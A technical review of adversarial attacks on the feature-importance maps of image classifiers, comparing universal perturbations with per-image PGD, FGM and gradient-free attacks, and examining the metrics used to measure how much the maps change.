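The inequality holds only if both attacks have the same constraints. Suppose the per-image attacker has to preserve the predicted label and the universal attacker doesn't. The shared perturbation may then flip an image's label, in which case the per-image attacker can't use it on that image. The same problem arises if one attack has an L2 budget and the other an L∞ budget.

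When both attacks follow the same rules, a universal attack can beat a per-image attack only if the per-image search missed its optimum on at least some images. In one of Oskouie and Farnia's tests, on handwritten digits, a UPI scored 1.501 and per-image PGD scored 1.024. An attacker can prevent this by including the shared perturbation among the candidates for each image and keeping the one that changes the map most. When the per-image attack scores higher, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, because both searches may have missed their optima.

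An attacker can also compute one perturbation for each group of images. With eight images, the attacker can compute eight separate perturbations, four that each serve a pair, two that each serve a group of four, or one for all eight. Any perturbation for a group of four can also be used on each pair inside it, so the best achievable average can only fall or stay level as the groups merge. Mummadi and colleagues prove this too, and warn that a perturbation for a small group may fit those images so closely that it fails on others.

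Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined how much class information is lost when one perturbation is computed for many images, using attacks that push images towards a chosen label. They relabelled each perturbed image with the class that its perturbation aimed at, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs from ten classes. The classifier could only learn from the class information in the perturbations. It reached 74.5% accuracy with perturbations computed for single images, 34.3% with perturbations computed for 16 images at once, and 19.1% with 256, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures measure how much a classifier can learn from the perturbations, not how strong they are as attacks, and nobody has yet shown that feature-importance maps behave similarly.

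### How far images share their fragile directions

The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, but the linear approximation from the previous section provides an estimate. Near image $i$, the squared change in the map is about $\delta^\top A_i \delta$, where $A_i = J_i^\top J_i$ and $J_i$ is the map's Jacobian. The best per-image perturbation with L2 norm at most $\varepsilon$ lies along the top eigenvector of $A_i$, the image's most fragile direction, and the squared change is then $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) derives upper bounds from this approximation, and the bounds held in all of the paper's roughly 10 million test attacks.

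For a shared perturbation, the average squared change is $\delta^\top \bar{A}\, \delta$, where $\bar{A}$ is the average of the matrices $A_i$. The best shared direction is therefore the top eigenvector of $\bar{A}$. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use an equivalent construction to change labels. They stack a hidden layer's Jacobians for many images into one matrix and look for the input vector that this matrix stretches most.

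A small example shows how the gap depends on the images. Take two images with

$$A_i = \mathbf{I} + 8\,u_i u_i^\top$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $u_i$ is a vector of length 1. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along $u_i$ changes map $i$ by a squared distance of $9\varepsilon^2$, and one at right angles to $u_i$ changes it by only $\varepsilon^2$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u_1$ and $u_2$, the average matrix $\mathbf{I} + 4(u_1u_1^\top + u_2u_2^\top)$ has the largest eigenvalue $5 + 4|\cos\theta|$. The table gives the average squared change in units of $\varepsilon^2$:

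| Angle $\theta$ | Per-image optimum | Universal optimum | Random direction, 2 inputs | Random direction, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1.0008 |
| 45° | 9 | 7.83 | 5 | 1.0008 |
| 90° | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1.0008 |

If the two images have the same fragile direction, a universal attack does as well as a per-image attack. If the directions are 90 degrees apart and each image has only two inputs, a universal attack can do no better than chance, because every direction gives an average of 5. With 10,000 inputs per image, the optimum is still 5, which is about five times the random baseline but far below the 9 that a per-image attack achieves. A universal attack can therefore easily beat random noise and still be much weaker than a per-image attack.

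Very different outcomes can also have the same average. At 90 degrees, a perturbation halfway between the two fragile directions changes both maps by 5, whereas one along $u_1$ changes the first map by 9 and the second by 1. Mummadi and colleagues describe a more severe version for labels. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises its average can raise it more by making the model extremely wrong on a few images than by flipping many labels. They therefore cap the loss for each image once confidence in the correct class drops to 0.2. For maps, L1 normalisation already limits how much one image can contribute to the average.

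More images make the universal attacker's task harder. If $n$ images have mutually perpendicular fragile directions, the universal optimum is $1 + 8/n$, which is 5 for two images, 2 for eight and 1.08 for a hundred. If every pair of directions meets at 45 degrees, the optimum falls only from 7.83 for two images towards 6.66 as $n$ grows.

The 45-degree case also shows how many training images an attacker needs. The best shared perturbation for two images changes their maps by 7.83 but the map of a new image by only 5.69. With 64 training images, the figures are 6.69 and 6.62, so more images would hardly help. Experiments on labels fit this pattern. Khrulkov and Oseledets changed 60% of VGG-19's labels on 50,000 images with a perturbation computed from 64 images, and 56% with one computed from 16. When fragile directions have less in common, the attacker needs more images. Oskouie and Farnia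 don't test how the strength of a UPI depends on the number of training images.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, turn this kind of alignment into a guarantee for label attacks. They compute a separate perturbation for each sample image, scale them all to length 1, stack them as the rows of a matrix and take its top right singular vector as the shared direction. Let $\mu$ be the average squared cosine of the angle between this direction and the per-image perturbations over the whole image distribution, so that $\mu = 1$ if they all lie on one line. For any $a$ between 0 and $\sqrt{\mu}$, they prove that

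$$\text{universal flip rate} \;\ge\; \text{per-image flip rate} - \frac{1-\mu}{1-a^2}$$

for a shared perturbation $1/a$ times as long as the longest per-image one. With $\mu = 0.9$ and $a = 0.5$, the universal attack loses at most 13.3 percentage points but may need twice the budget. The result also assumes that any perturbation flips an image's label if it reaches far enough in the direction of that image's own perturbation.

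The proof has another gap, because it lets the sign of the shared vector differ from image to image. An attacker who must use one sign for all images is guaranteed only half the stated rate. The sign matters less for maps, since under the linear approximation $\delta$ and $-\delta$ change a map by the same amount.

### The UPI objective and UPI-Grad

Oskouie and Farnia define a UPI as the solution of

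$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\bigl(I(x_i),\, I(x_i + \delta + Z)\bigr)\right], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})$$

Here $Z$ is noise made up of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mathbb{E}_Z$ is the average over that noise. The noise smooths the objective. Its main purpose is to deal with the zero gradient at $\delta = 0$.

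They choose $\sigma$ much smaller than $\varepsilon$, but $\sigma$ describes a single entry of the noise, while $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the whole perturbation. The total length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has $d = 12{,}288$, so even $\sigma = \varepsilon/100$ gives noise about 11% longer than $\varepsilon$ allows.

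Averaging over the noise doesn't always remove the zero gradient either. If the distance is exactly $\delta^\top A\, \delta$, the noise only adds a constant to its average, and the gradient at zero is still zero. An algorithm that draws one noise vector at a time avoids the problem, because the gradient at a single noisy point is generally not zero. The algorithm UPI-Grad works in this way:

1. Draw a noise vector and use it as the first $\delta$.
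2. Take a minibatch, which is a small group of training images, and draw a fresh noise vector $z$.
3. For each image $x$ in the minibatch, compute the gradient, with respect to $\delta$, of the squared distance between the maps of $x$ and $x + \delta + z$. Add the average of these gradients, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$, to $\delta$.
4. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$.
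5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of passes through the training set, then return $\delta$.

Under the linear approximation, the average step points along $\bar{A}\delta$, so UPI-Grad is a gradual form of power iteration. It approaches the top eigenvector of $\bar{A}$, which is the best shared direction.

Oskouie and Farnia warn that a local search like this can stop at a poor solution, and they cite the symmetry of the objective around $\delta = 0$ as a particular difficulty. Poor local maxima can appear only where real maps depart from the linear approximation. Under the approximation, if $\bar{A}$ has a single top direction, the only local maxima are the two opposite perturbations along it. Both are equally good, so the symmetry does no harm.

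The choice of $D$ is a less obvious handicap, because it makes UPI-Grad maximise something slightly different from what the experiment measures. UPI-Grad maximises the average squared distance, but the dissimilarity score divides each distance by the norm of the original map. Consider one map spread evenly over 10 pixels and another spread evenly over 1,000. After L1 normalisation their L2 norms are 0.316 and 0.0316. A dissimilarity score of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.025 for the first map and 0.00025 for the second, so UPI-Grad gives the first image 100 times the weight. Per-image PGD doesn't have this problem, because the norm of the original map is constant for any one image, so maximising the squared distance also maximises the dissimilarity score.

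### UPI-PCA and its two propositions

Oskouie and Farnia's other algorithm, UPI-PCA, looks only for a good direction. The name refers to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The derivation starts by giving each image its own multiplier $c_i$, which can be positive or negative:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{c_i}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[D_i(c_i\delta + Z)\bigr] - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c_i^2\Bigr\}$$

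As before, $D_i$ is the change that a perturbation causes in the map of image $i$. The $\lambda$ term penalises large multipliers. A real universal attacker cannot choose a multiplier for each image and must add the same $\delta$, with the same sign and length, to all of them.

Proposition 1 replaces this problem with a simpler one. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $D$ with respect to the noise, averaged over the noise, for image $i$. The proposition assumes that moving the image by a distance $t$ never changes $D$ by more than $Lt$, and that $\tau = L\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon^2/\sigma$ is smaller than $\lambda$. Then, for every $\delta$ within the L2 budget, the amount that image $i$ gains from its best multiplier, compared with $c_i = 0$, satisfies

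$$\frac{(\delta^\top g_i)^2}{2(\lambda + \tau)} \;\le\; \text{gain}_i \;\le\; \frac{(\delta^\top g_i)^2}{2(\lambda - \tau)}$$

The printed version omits both factors of 2, which come from the last step of the proof, where the maximum of $ca - bc^2/2$ over $c$ is $a^2/(2b)$. The omission doesn't change the best direction. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\tau$, the gain is nearly proportional to $(\delta^\top g_i)^2$, so the attacker can maximise the average of that quantity instead.

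Proposition 1 gives a useful guarantee only for tiny perturbations, not for an attack that uses the full budget. If $\lambda$ is at least $2\tau$, the two bounds differ by at most a factor of 3, but the assumptions then limit the length of $c_i\delta$ to $2\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. With 12,288 inputs and $\sigma = \varepsilon/100$, that is less than one five-thousandth of the budget. If $\lambda$ is close to $\tau$, the perturbations can be longer, but the upper bound becomes too loose to be useful.

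Proposition 2 solves the simpler problem. Stack the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ as the rows of a matrix $G$. Under an L2 budget, the best $\delta$ is the top right singular vector of $G$, scaled to length $\varepsilon$. The proof rewrites the sum of $(\delta^\top g_i)^2$ as $\delta^\top G^\top G\,\delta$, which is largest along the top eigenvector of $G^\top G$. (The appendix has $GG^\top$, which would be right for gradients stacked as columns.)

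The top singular vector is the line along which the gradients have the largest total squared component. Suppose three images have the gradients (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (0, 1), because the first entries cancel. The squared components add up to 18 along the first axis and only 3 along the second, so the top singular vector is (1, 0). Squaring makes opposite gradients add up instead of cancelling, which makes sense if pushing either way along the line disturbs the map.

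The UPI-PCA algorithm runs the same loop as UPI-Grad with a different step 3. For each image in the minibatch it computes the gradient $G_i$ of the squared distance at $x + z$, close to the original image, and then updates

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\delta^\top G_i)\, G_i$$

where $m$ is the size of the minibatch. With $\delta = (1, 0)$ and the three gradients above, the terms of the sum are (9, 3), (9, −3) and (0, 0). They add up to (18, 0), so the direction of $\delta$ stays the same. The algorithm is a stochastic power method, meaning power iteration that uses a random sample of the data at each step. Like FGM, it never computes a map at $x + \delta$, so it can't make use of sensitivities that appear only further from the original image.

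Oskouie and Farnia report results for two versions, UPI-PCA-PGD and UPI-PCA-FGM, but they don't define the difference or link to code that would show it. Their printed algorithm contains no per-image PGD or FGM attack, though their introduction describes UPI-PCA as the top singular vector of FGM perturbations. Kamath and colleagues name their variants after the per-image attack that produces the rows of the matrix. For example, SVD-FGSM uses the fast gradient sign method. The PGD and FGM suffixes may follow the same pattern, with rows from PGD in one version and from FGM in the other, but this is a guess.

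### A mismatch between Proposition 2 and the algorithm

The algorithm computes something slightly different from the vector in Proposition 2. The proposition averages each image's gradient over the noise and then takes products, whereas the algorithm takes products of gradients at single noisy points and averages only over many updates. Oskouie and Farnia don't discuss this difference, so what follows is an analysis of their formulas, not a result from their paper.

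Suppose the squared distance for image $i$ is exactly $z^\top A_i z$. Its gradient at the noise vector $z$ is $2A_i z$, and this averages to zero because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. Every row of $G$ is then zero, and Proposition 2 gives no direction at all. The products don't cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[G_i G_i^\top\bigr] = 4\,A_i\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[zz^\top\bigr]\, A_i = 4\sigma^2 A_i^2$$

The algorithm therefore approaches the top eigenvector of the average of the *squared* matrices $A_i^2$. It still finds a useful direction, but not for the reason given in the proposition.

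The problem extends beyond exactly quadratic distances. Stein's lemma, a formula for Gaussian averages that Oskouie and Farnia use to prove Proposition 1, gives $g_i = \mathbb{E}[D_i(Z)\,Z]/\sigma^2$. If $z$ and $-z$ always change the map equally, their contributions cancel and $g_i$ is zero. The matrix in Proposition 2 therefore depends only on how differently each map responds to opposite perturbations.

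Squaring the matrices doesn't change the best direction in the example with two images at an angle $\theta$, but it can in other cases. Suppose a perturbation along the first axis changes one image's map by $5\varepsilon^2$ and leaves the maps of two other images unchanged, while a perturbation along the second axis changes those two maps by $3\varepsilon^2$ each and leaves the first unchanged. The totals are 5 for the first axis and 6 for the second, so UPI-Grad moves towards the second. After squaring, the totals are 25 and 18, so UPI-PCA moves towards the first. Its average change is $1.67\varepsilon^2$, although $2\varepsilon^2$ was possible, because squaring gives extra weight to the image with the most fragile map.

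### The cost of attacking many images

Nearly all the computation in these attacks goes into gradients of the distance between maps. The table counts one unit for each such gradient on one image:

| Attack | Cost in advance | Cost for $N$ new images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with $P$ steps | 0 | $NP$ |
| FGM | 0 | $N$ |
| UPI-Grad or UPI-PCA, $n$ training images, $E$ passes | $nE$ | 0 |

PGD with the 150 steps that Oskouie and Farnia used needs 1.5 million gradients for 10,000 images, while FGM needs 10,000. They don't report how many passes through the training images they used to compute a UPI. If it took ten passes through the 100,000 images of Tiny-ImageNet, the UPI would need one million gradients. That is fewer than PGD needs if the attacker has more than about 6,700 target images, but fewer than FGM needs only if there are more than a million. If 64 training images and 150 passes were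 enough, the UPI would need 9,600 gradients, which is fewer than PGD needs for 65 or more target images.

The singular-vector methods can run without storing the stacked Jacobian, which Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate would take up roughly 30 terabytes for one VGG-19 layer and 64 images. Power iteration needs only the products of this matrix and its transpose with a vector, which software can compute directly. Khrulkov and Oseledets got good accuracy with about 60 iterations.

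On live video, the number of gradients an attacker must compute per second matters more than the total. At 30 frames per second, 150-step PGD would need 4,500 gradients every second and FGM would need 30, while a universal attacker computes none. The universal attacker may not have to alter the digital image either. Mummadi and colleagues cite an attack in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera adds nearly the same perturbation to every picture it takes.

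## Experiments on per-image attacks

Most researchers who have attacked importance maps one image at a time have used some form of PGD. Ghorbani and colleagues established this approach, and Dombrowski and colleagues later steered maps towards chosen targets. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, varied the budget and the type of map. Two recent studies include transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. *eXIAA* tested a transformer alongside an older network, and Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.

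The budgets below are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Study | Network | Images | Budget | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | SqueezeNet | 512 from ImageNet | L∞ up to 8 | 300 | Must stay the same |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | VGG-16 | 100 from ImageNet per map type | No fixed limit | 500 to 1,500 | Penalty on output changes; no label changed |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, ResNet-20 | 1,000 from ImageNet, 500 each from CIFAR-10 and Flower | L∞ of 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 50 | Must stay the same |
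| *eXIAA* | ResNet-18, ViT-B16 | From 500 ImageNet classes | Blend of 3% to 15% | 1, without a gradient | No constraint; confidence measured |
| Babadi and Karimipour | Three CLIP models | Number not reported | 4 in one comparison | 400 in that comparison | Penalty on label changes |

None of these studies used FGM to maximise the change in an importance map.

### Optimised attacks against random noise

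Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise that moved every pixel up or down by the full budget. At ε = 8, this noise left less than 30% overlap among the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. That held for all three map types they tested: the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values for the image with those for a reference image. An optimised attack with the same budget could therefore lower the overlap by at most a further 30 percentage points.

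The top-k and mass-center attacks were still far more effective than noise on both overlap and rank correlation. The two attacks scored almost the same on these measures, but the mass-center attack changed the maps more visibly. Ghorbani and colleagues added a third measure, the distance that the map's centre of mass moves, and found that it agreed best with their visual impression. Noise moved the centre of mass much less, because it disturbed small pockets of the map but left the overall shape largely intact.

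Integrated gradients was the hardest map to attack on all three measures. The CIFAR-10 images were less fragile than the ImageNet ones, which the researchers attributed to CIFAR-10 images having fewer pixels. But the two experiments also used different networks. The ImageNet experiment used a pretrained SqueezeNet, while the CIFAR-10 experiment used the researchers' own small network, which had 73% accuracy. The overlap scores aren't directly comparable either, because the top 100 pixels make up about 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, while the top 1,000 make up about 2% of an ImageNet image. Two unrelated maps would therefore overlap by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

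Ghorbani and colleagues tried a single gradient-sign step against influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training images that affected it most instead of scoring input features. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, one step at ε = 8 left on average only two of the original five most influential training images in the top five. Random noise of about ε = 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. The attack lowers the influence scores of particular training images instead of maximising a distance, so it needs no random start.

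### Steering a map towards a chosen target

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to make an image's map resemble a chosen target, which is harder than scrambling the map. For each test, they drew two ImageNet photographs at random, used the map of one as the target, and altered the other until its map resembled the target. In one example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. In another, the map showed a message that someone had manipulated it.

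They ran 100 such tests for each of six map types: the simple gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and three methods that pass relevance or modified gradients backwards through the network. The maps were close to their targets for all six types. No image's label changed, and the median change in the network's output vector had a length of about 0.001. They got comparable results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, using 2,000 to 4,000 steps, and also attacked one map type on CIFAR-10.

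Random noise is not a plausible explanation for this. It can push pixels out of the top 1,000, but it is very unlikely to make a particular cat appear in the feature-importance map for an image of a dog.

The experiment shows less exactly how large a perturbation the attacker needs. The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, and the algorithm clips pixels only to the valid brightness range, so this is gradient descent without PGD's projection onto a budget. The altered images stayed very similar to the originals on three standard measures, but those measures can't be converted into an ε. The results therefore can't be compared with those of Ghorbani and colleagues to show which attack is more effective within a given budget.

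### Varying the budget and the type of map

Wang and colleagues ran each attack at four budgets and summarized the results as the area under the curve of the score against $\log_2 \varepsilon$. The logarithm runs from 1 to 4, so dividing the area by 3 gives the average score over that range. The next table gives these averages for their top-k attack. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two maps, so it is 0 when the maps are proportional.

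| Images | Map | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Gradient × input | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Flower, 64 × 64 | Gradient × input | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.25 |

If two maps have equal L2 norms, the dissimilarity score is the square root of twice the cosine distance. A cosine distance of 0.31 then corresponds to a dissimilarity score of about 0.79.

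Integrated gradients was again harder to attack. Across three sets of images, four measures and two attacks, it changed less than the gradient map in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the movement of the centre of mass on CIFAR-10 under the top-k attack. Larger images did not always have more fragile maps. The maps of the Flower images changed less than those of the CIFAR-10 images, although the Flower images have four times as many pixels and both sets went through a ResNet-20.

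The pooled results for the four budgets don't show how much an attacker gains from a larger one. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) also reports attacks with several budgets (2, 4, 8 and 12), using 50 steps of size 1 against integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. The test compared training methods, and the specially trained network was more robust than the ordinary one at every budget.

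The effect of the number of steps is even less clear. Both 300 steps of size 0.5 and 50 steps of size 1 leave many steps for adjustment after a pixel reaches the edge of an ε = 8 budget. But none of these studies reports results for the same attack stopped after different numbers of steps, so we can't tell whether 300 steps work better than 50, or 50 better than one.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker has to know which map the user will see. They computed mass-center attacks against the gradient maps of 200 ImageNet images and measured how much other maps of the same images changed. The average cosine distance was 0.34 for the gradient map and 0.26 for integrated gradients. A top-k attack aimed directly at integrated gradients produced a similar distance, 0.25, though that test used a different objective and number of images. The transferred attack also takes much less computation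 than a direct one, because each integrated gradients map in this study required computing 50 gradients.

### An attack without gradients

The method in *eXIAA* (November 2025) is neither PGD nor FGM. The attacker never differentiates a map and needs only the model's predictions and explanations:

1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely for the image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
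2. From a collection of images of that class, take one that the model classifies with very high confidence.
3. Compute its map and select a share of the features with the highest positive scores.
4. Blend those pixel values into the original image at the same positions, with a weight α between 0.03 and 0.15.

The blend can change a pixel value by at most the blend weight α times the full brightness range. Only the lowest weight, which allows changes of about 8, is comparable with the usual L∞ budget. The table below gives results for simple gradient maps when the attacker blends in the top 20% of positive features. The score, which is the L1 counterpart of the dissimilarity score, is the sum of the absolute changes in the map divided by the sum of the original map's absolute values. The baseline is Gaussian noise.

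| Weight α | Largest possible pixel change | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8 | 56.4% | 45.7% | 57.7% | 30.3% |
| 0.09 | 23 | 75.5% | 65.7% | 101.8% | 60.9% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 81.7% | 73.9% | 119.4% | 75.0% |

On ResNet-18, noise alone achieves more than four-fifths of the attack's score at every weight, so most of the damage comes from disturbing the image at all. As the perturbation grows, noise's score rises slightly more than the attack's, and the gap shrinks from 10.7 percentage points to 7.8. On the transformer, ViT-B16, the gap is wider and grows with the weight.

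When the attacker blended in only the top 1% or 5% of features on ResNet-18, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP map more than the attack did at all five weights. (DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images.) With 1% of features and α = 0.03, for example, the scores were 11.5% for the attack and 15.1% for noise. A person would also find the change hardest to notice in these settings.

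The method does not force the label to stay the same. Across the settings in the table, the average change in confidence on ResNet-18 rose from 1.5 percentage points at the lowest weight to 9.6 at the highest, so some of the change in the map may reflect a change in the prediction.

### Explanations from vision-language models

CLIP represents images and pieces of text as vectors in a shared space, and labels an image with the text whose vector is closest. A CLIP map scores each patch of the image by how similar its vector is to that of a word such as "bench". In May 2026, Babadi and Karimipour published X-Shift, an attack that makes the patches' vectors more similar to that of another word, such as "ground", and uses a penalty to preserve the image's original label.

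Like PGD, X-Shift takes a signed gradient step and then applies a projection in each round. Its projection keeps the largest changes and resets the rest to zero, which limits how many pixel values change, whereas PGD limits the size of the change. The printed algorithm adds the gradient of a loss that the method is supposed to minimise, so a working version would have to subtract it.

The researchers measure the overlap of the highest-scoring patches as intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of equal size, an IoU of $u$ means that a share $2u/(1+u)$ of the original top patches stays on top. Converted in this way, their results for the three CLIP models are:

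| Images | IoU | Top patches that stay on top |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

The attacks barely changed the predictions, with no reported probability change above 0.004. But they didn't change the explanation maps much either, especially on Flickr30k, and without a noise baseline we can't tell how much of that change the optimisation caused.

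A test of the attack's components makes its effect even harder to judge. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the loss that targets the map, the IoU should have risen, because nothing was pushing the map away from its original form. Instead, the IoU fell from 0.786 to 0.724. A lower IoU means a larger change, but they describe 0.724 as negligible movement and 0.786 as strong movement.

FGM and PGD attacks on CLIP's labels, run with a budget of 128 (32 times X-Shift's), changed the feature-importance maps more than X-Shift did on both models tested, but they flipped the label every time. X-Shift's advantage is therefore that it keeps the label with a small perturbation. The comparison doesn't show which method would change the maps more at equal budgets.

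### Whether overlap measures exaggerate the damage

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that small, harmless shifts in the map account for much of the reported fragility. Suppose the highest-scoring pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, and an attack moves the line one pixel to the right. The top-k overlap drops from 100% to zero, although nobody would read the map differently. The same objection applies to the dissimilarity score that Oskouie and Farnia use, which would be √2 whether the line moved one pixel or to the other side of the image.

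Their alternative, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within $w$ pixels of it, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. With $w = 1$, the shifted line scores 100%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, the plain overlap after the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues was about 40%, but the LENS score was more than 90%.

The allowance for nearby pixels also raises the score of maps that have nothing to do with each other. With $w = 3$, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, the share of the image within reach of at least one of them would be

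$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{49}{50{,}176}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%$$

Two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would therefore score about 62% on this version of LENS but only 2% on plain overlap. This difference affects how to read the scores that Kamath and colleagues report for random noise on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The corrected columns below rescale each score so that the chance level is 0 and identical maps score 100%.

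| Map | Plain overlap | LENS, $w = 3$ | Plain overlap, corrected | LENS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 38% | 79% | 37% | 44% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% | 25% | 24% |

The correction removes most of the apparent improvement. It is probably too large, because the top pixels of real maps tend to cluster, so less of the image is near them and the chance level is lower. Even so, a LENS score of 71% is much weaker evidence of a stable map than it looks.

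Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs with maps of noisy or attacked copies. They counted a response as agreeing with LENS if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the altered map. They counted it as agreeing with plain overlap only if the participant preferred the original map. By this count, 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with plain overlap, but an even spread over the four outcomes would have given 75% and 25%. The survey suggests that many altered maps still seemed to fit the picture, which is a weaker claim than that the maps had not changed.

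Other researchers looked at maps and drew a different conclusion. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) reports results with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how many pairs of pixels keep their order, rather than Spearman's. Kendall's gave consistently lower values and agreed better with what the researchers saw in the maps.

Rank correlation has a separate problem. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proves that, as long as two rankings don't tend to run in opposite directions, their expected Spearman correlation is lowest when they are unrelated. An attack that turns a map into noise can thus score better than one that moves the importance from a truck to a cloud and leaves the other pixels in order, even though the second map is more likely to mislead someone.

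These objections weaken claims about how badly an attack damages a map, but they don't show that the attacks fail. The target maps chosen by Dombrowski and colleagues differ from the originals by much more than a shift of a few pixels, and the mass-center attack also moves the centre of mass much further than that. It is less clear that the attacks do more damage than random noise. Kamath and colleagues report that noise can be as strong as the standard attacks on the usual measures, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues found their attacks far stronger than noise. A high LENS score under an ordinary top-k attack also doesn't prove that a map is safe from an attack aimed at LENS itself. Kamath and colleagues tried such an attack, but it was weaker than the original on both measures, and they concluded that a strong one may need a fundamentally different method.

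### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that the gradient is correct both before and after an attack, and attribute the problem to how abruptly the network changes. On this view, the attacks expose a defect in classifiers that a map would fail to show if it stayed the same. Kiourti and colleagues argue that when researchers use attacks to grade a mapping method, the grade depends partly on how robust the network is, so a good method can fail because the network is not robust.

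How much an attack changes a map depends on the map's formula as well as the network. Wang and colleagues attacked the gradient map and integrated gradients on the same networks with the same budgets, and integrated gradients almost always changed less.

The usual argument for expecting maps to be stable is that a small change to the image should have little effect on the prediction, and therefore on the explanation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) calls this debatable, because small adversarial perturbations can change a prediction completely. That is a good reason to distrust attacks that ignore the label, but a weak objection to the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, who changed the map while holding all the outputs almost constant.

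*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains how a gradient can be correct and still mislead. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and the paper treats them as a surface in it, called the data manifold. A theorem states that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen derivatives at right angles to the surface. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every realistic image and still have very different gradients.

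Suppose two pixels have the same brightness $t$ in every real image. One network computes $2x_1$ and another computes $2x_2$. Both output $2t$ on all real images, but the normalised gradient map is (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. Each map correctly describes what would happen if one pixel changed without the other, which never happens in real images. A nonlinear network could behave like the first network near one image and like the second near another. Its maps for the two images would then differ sharply, but its predictions on real images would not reveal the difference.

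Whether the map or the network is at fault depends on what the user takes the map to mean. If the map is meant to show the network's sensitivity at one exact input, the map is right and the network is fragile. But most users want to know which parts of the picture led to the decision, and a map that depends on unrealistic pixel changes is a poor guide to that, whether or not the network is fragile. Per-image and universal attacks can be compared without settling this, provided that both are tested on the same network and the same type of map.

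### Attacks on deployed systems

The researchers ran their experiments on public pretrained models or on networks they had trained themselves, and none of these studies documents an attack on a system in use. The medical cases are hypothetical. Babadi and Karimipour, for example, imagine an attacker who moves the highlighted region on a chest X-ray without changing the diagnosis of pneumonia.

*eXIAA* argues that attacks on explanations have received too little attention because earlier attacks are so demanding, requiring access to the model, many steps, or in some cases the ability to change the model's weights. The paper's own method requires none of these, but the attacker still needs a system that returns explanations as well as predictions.

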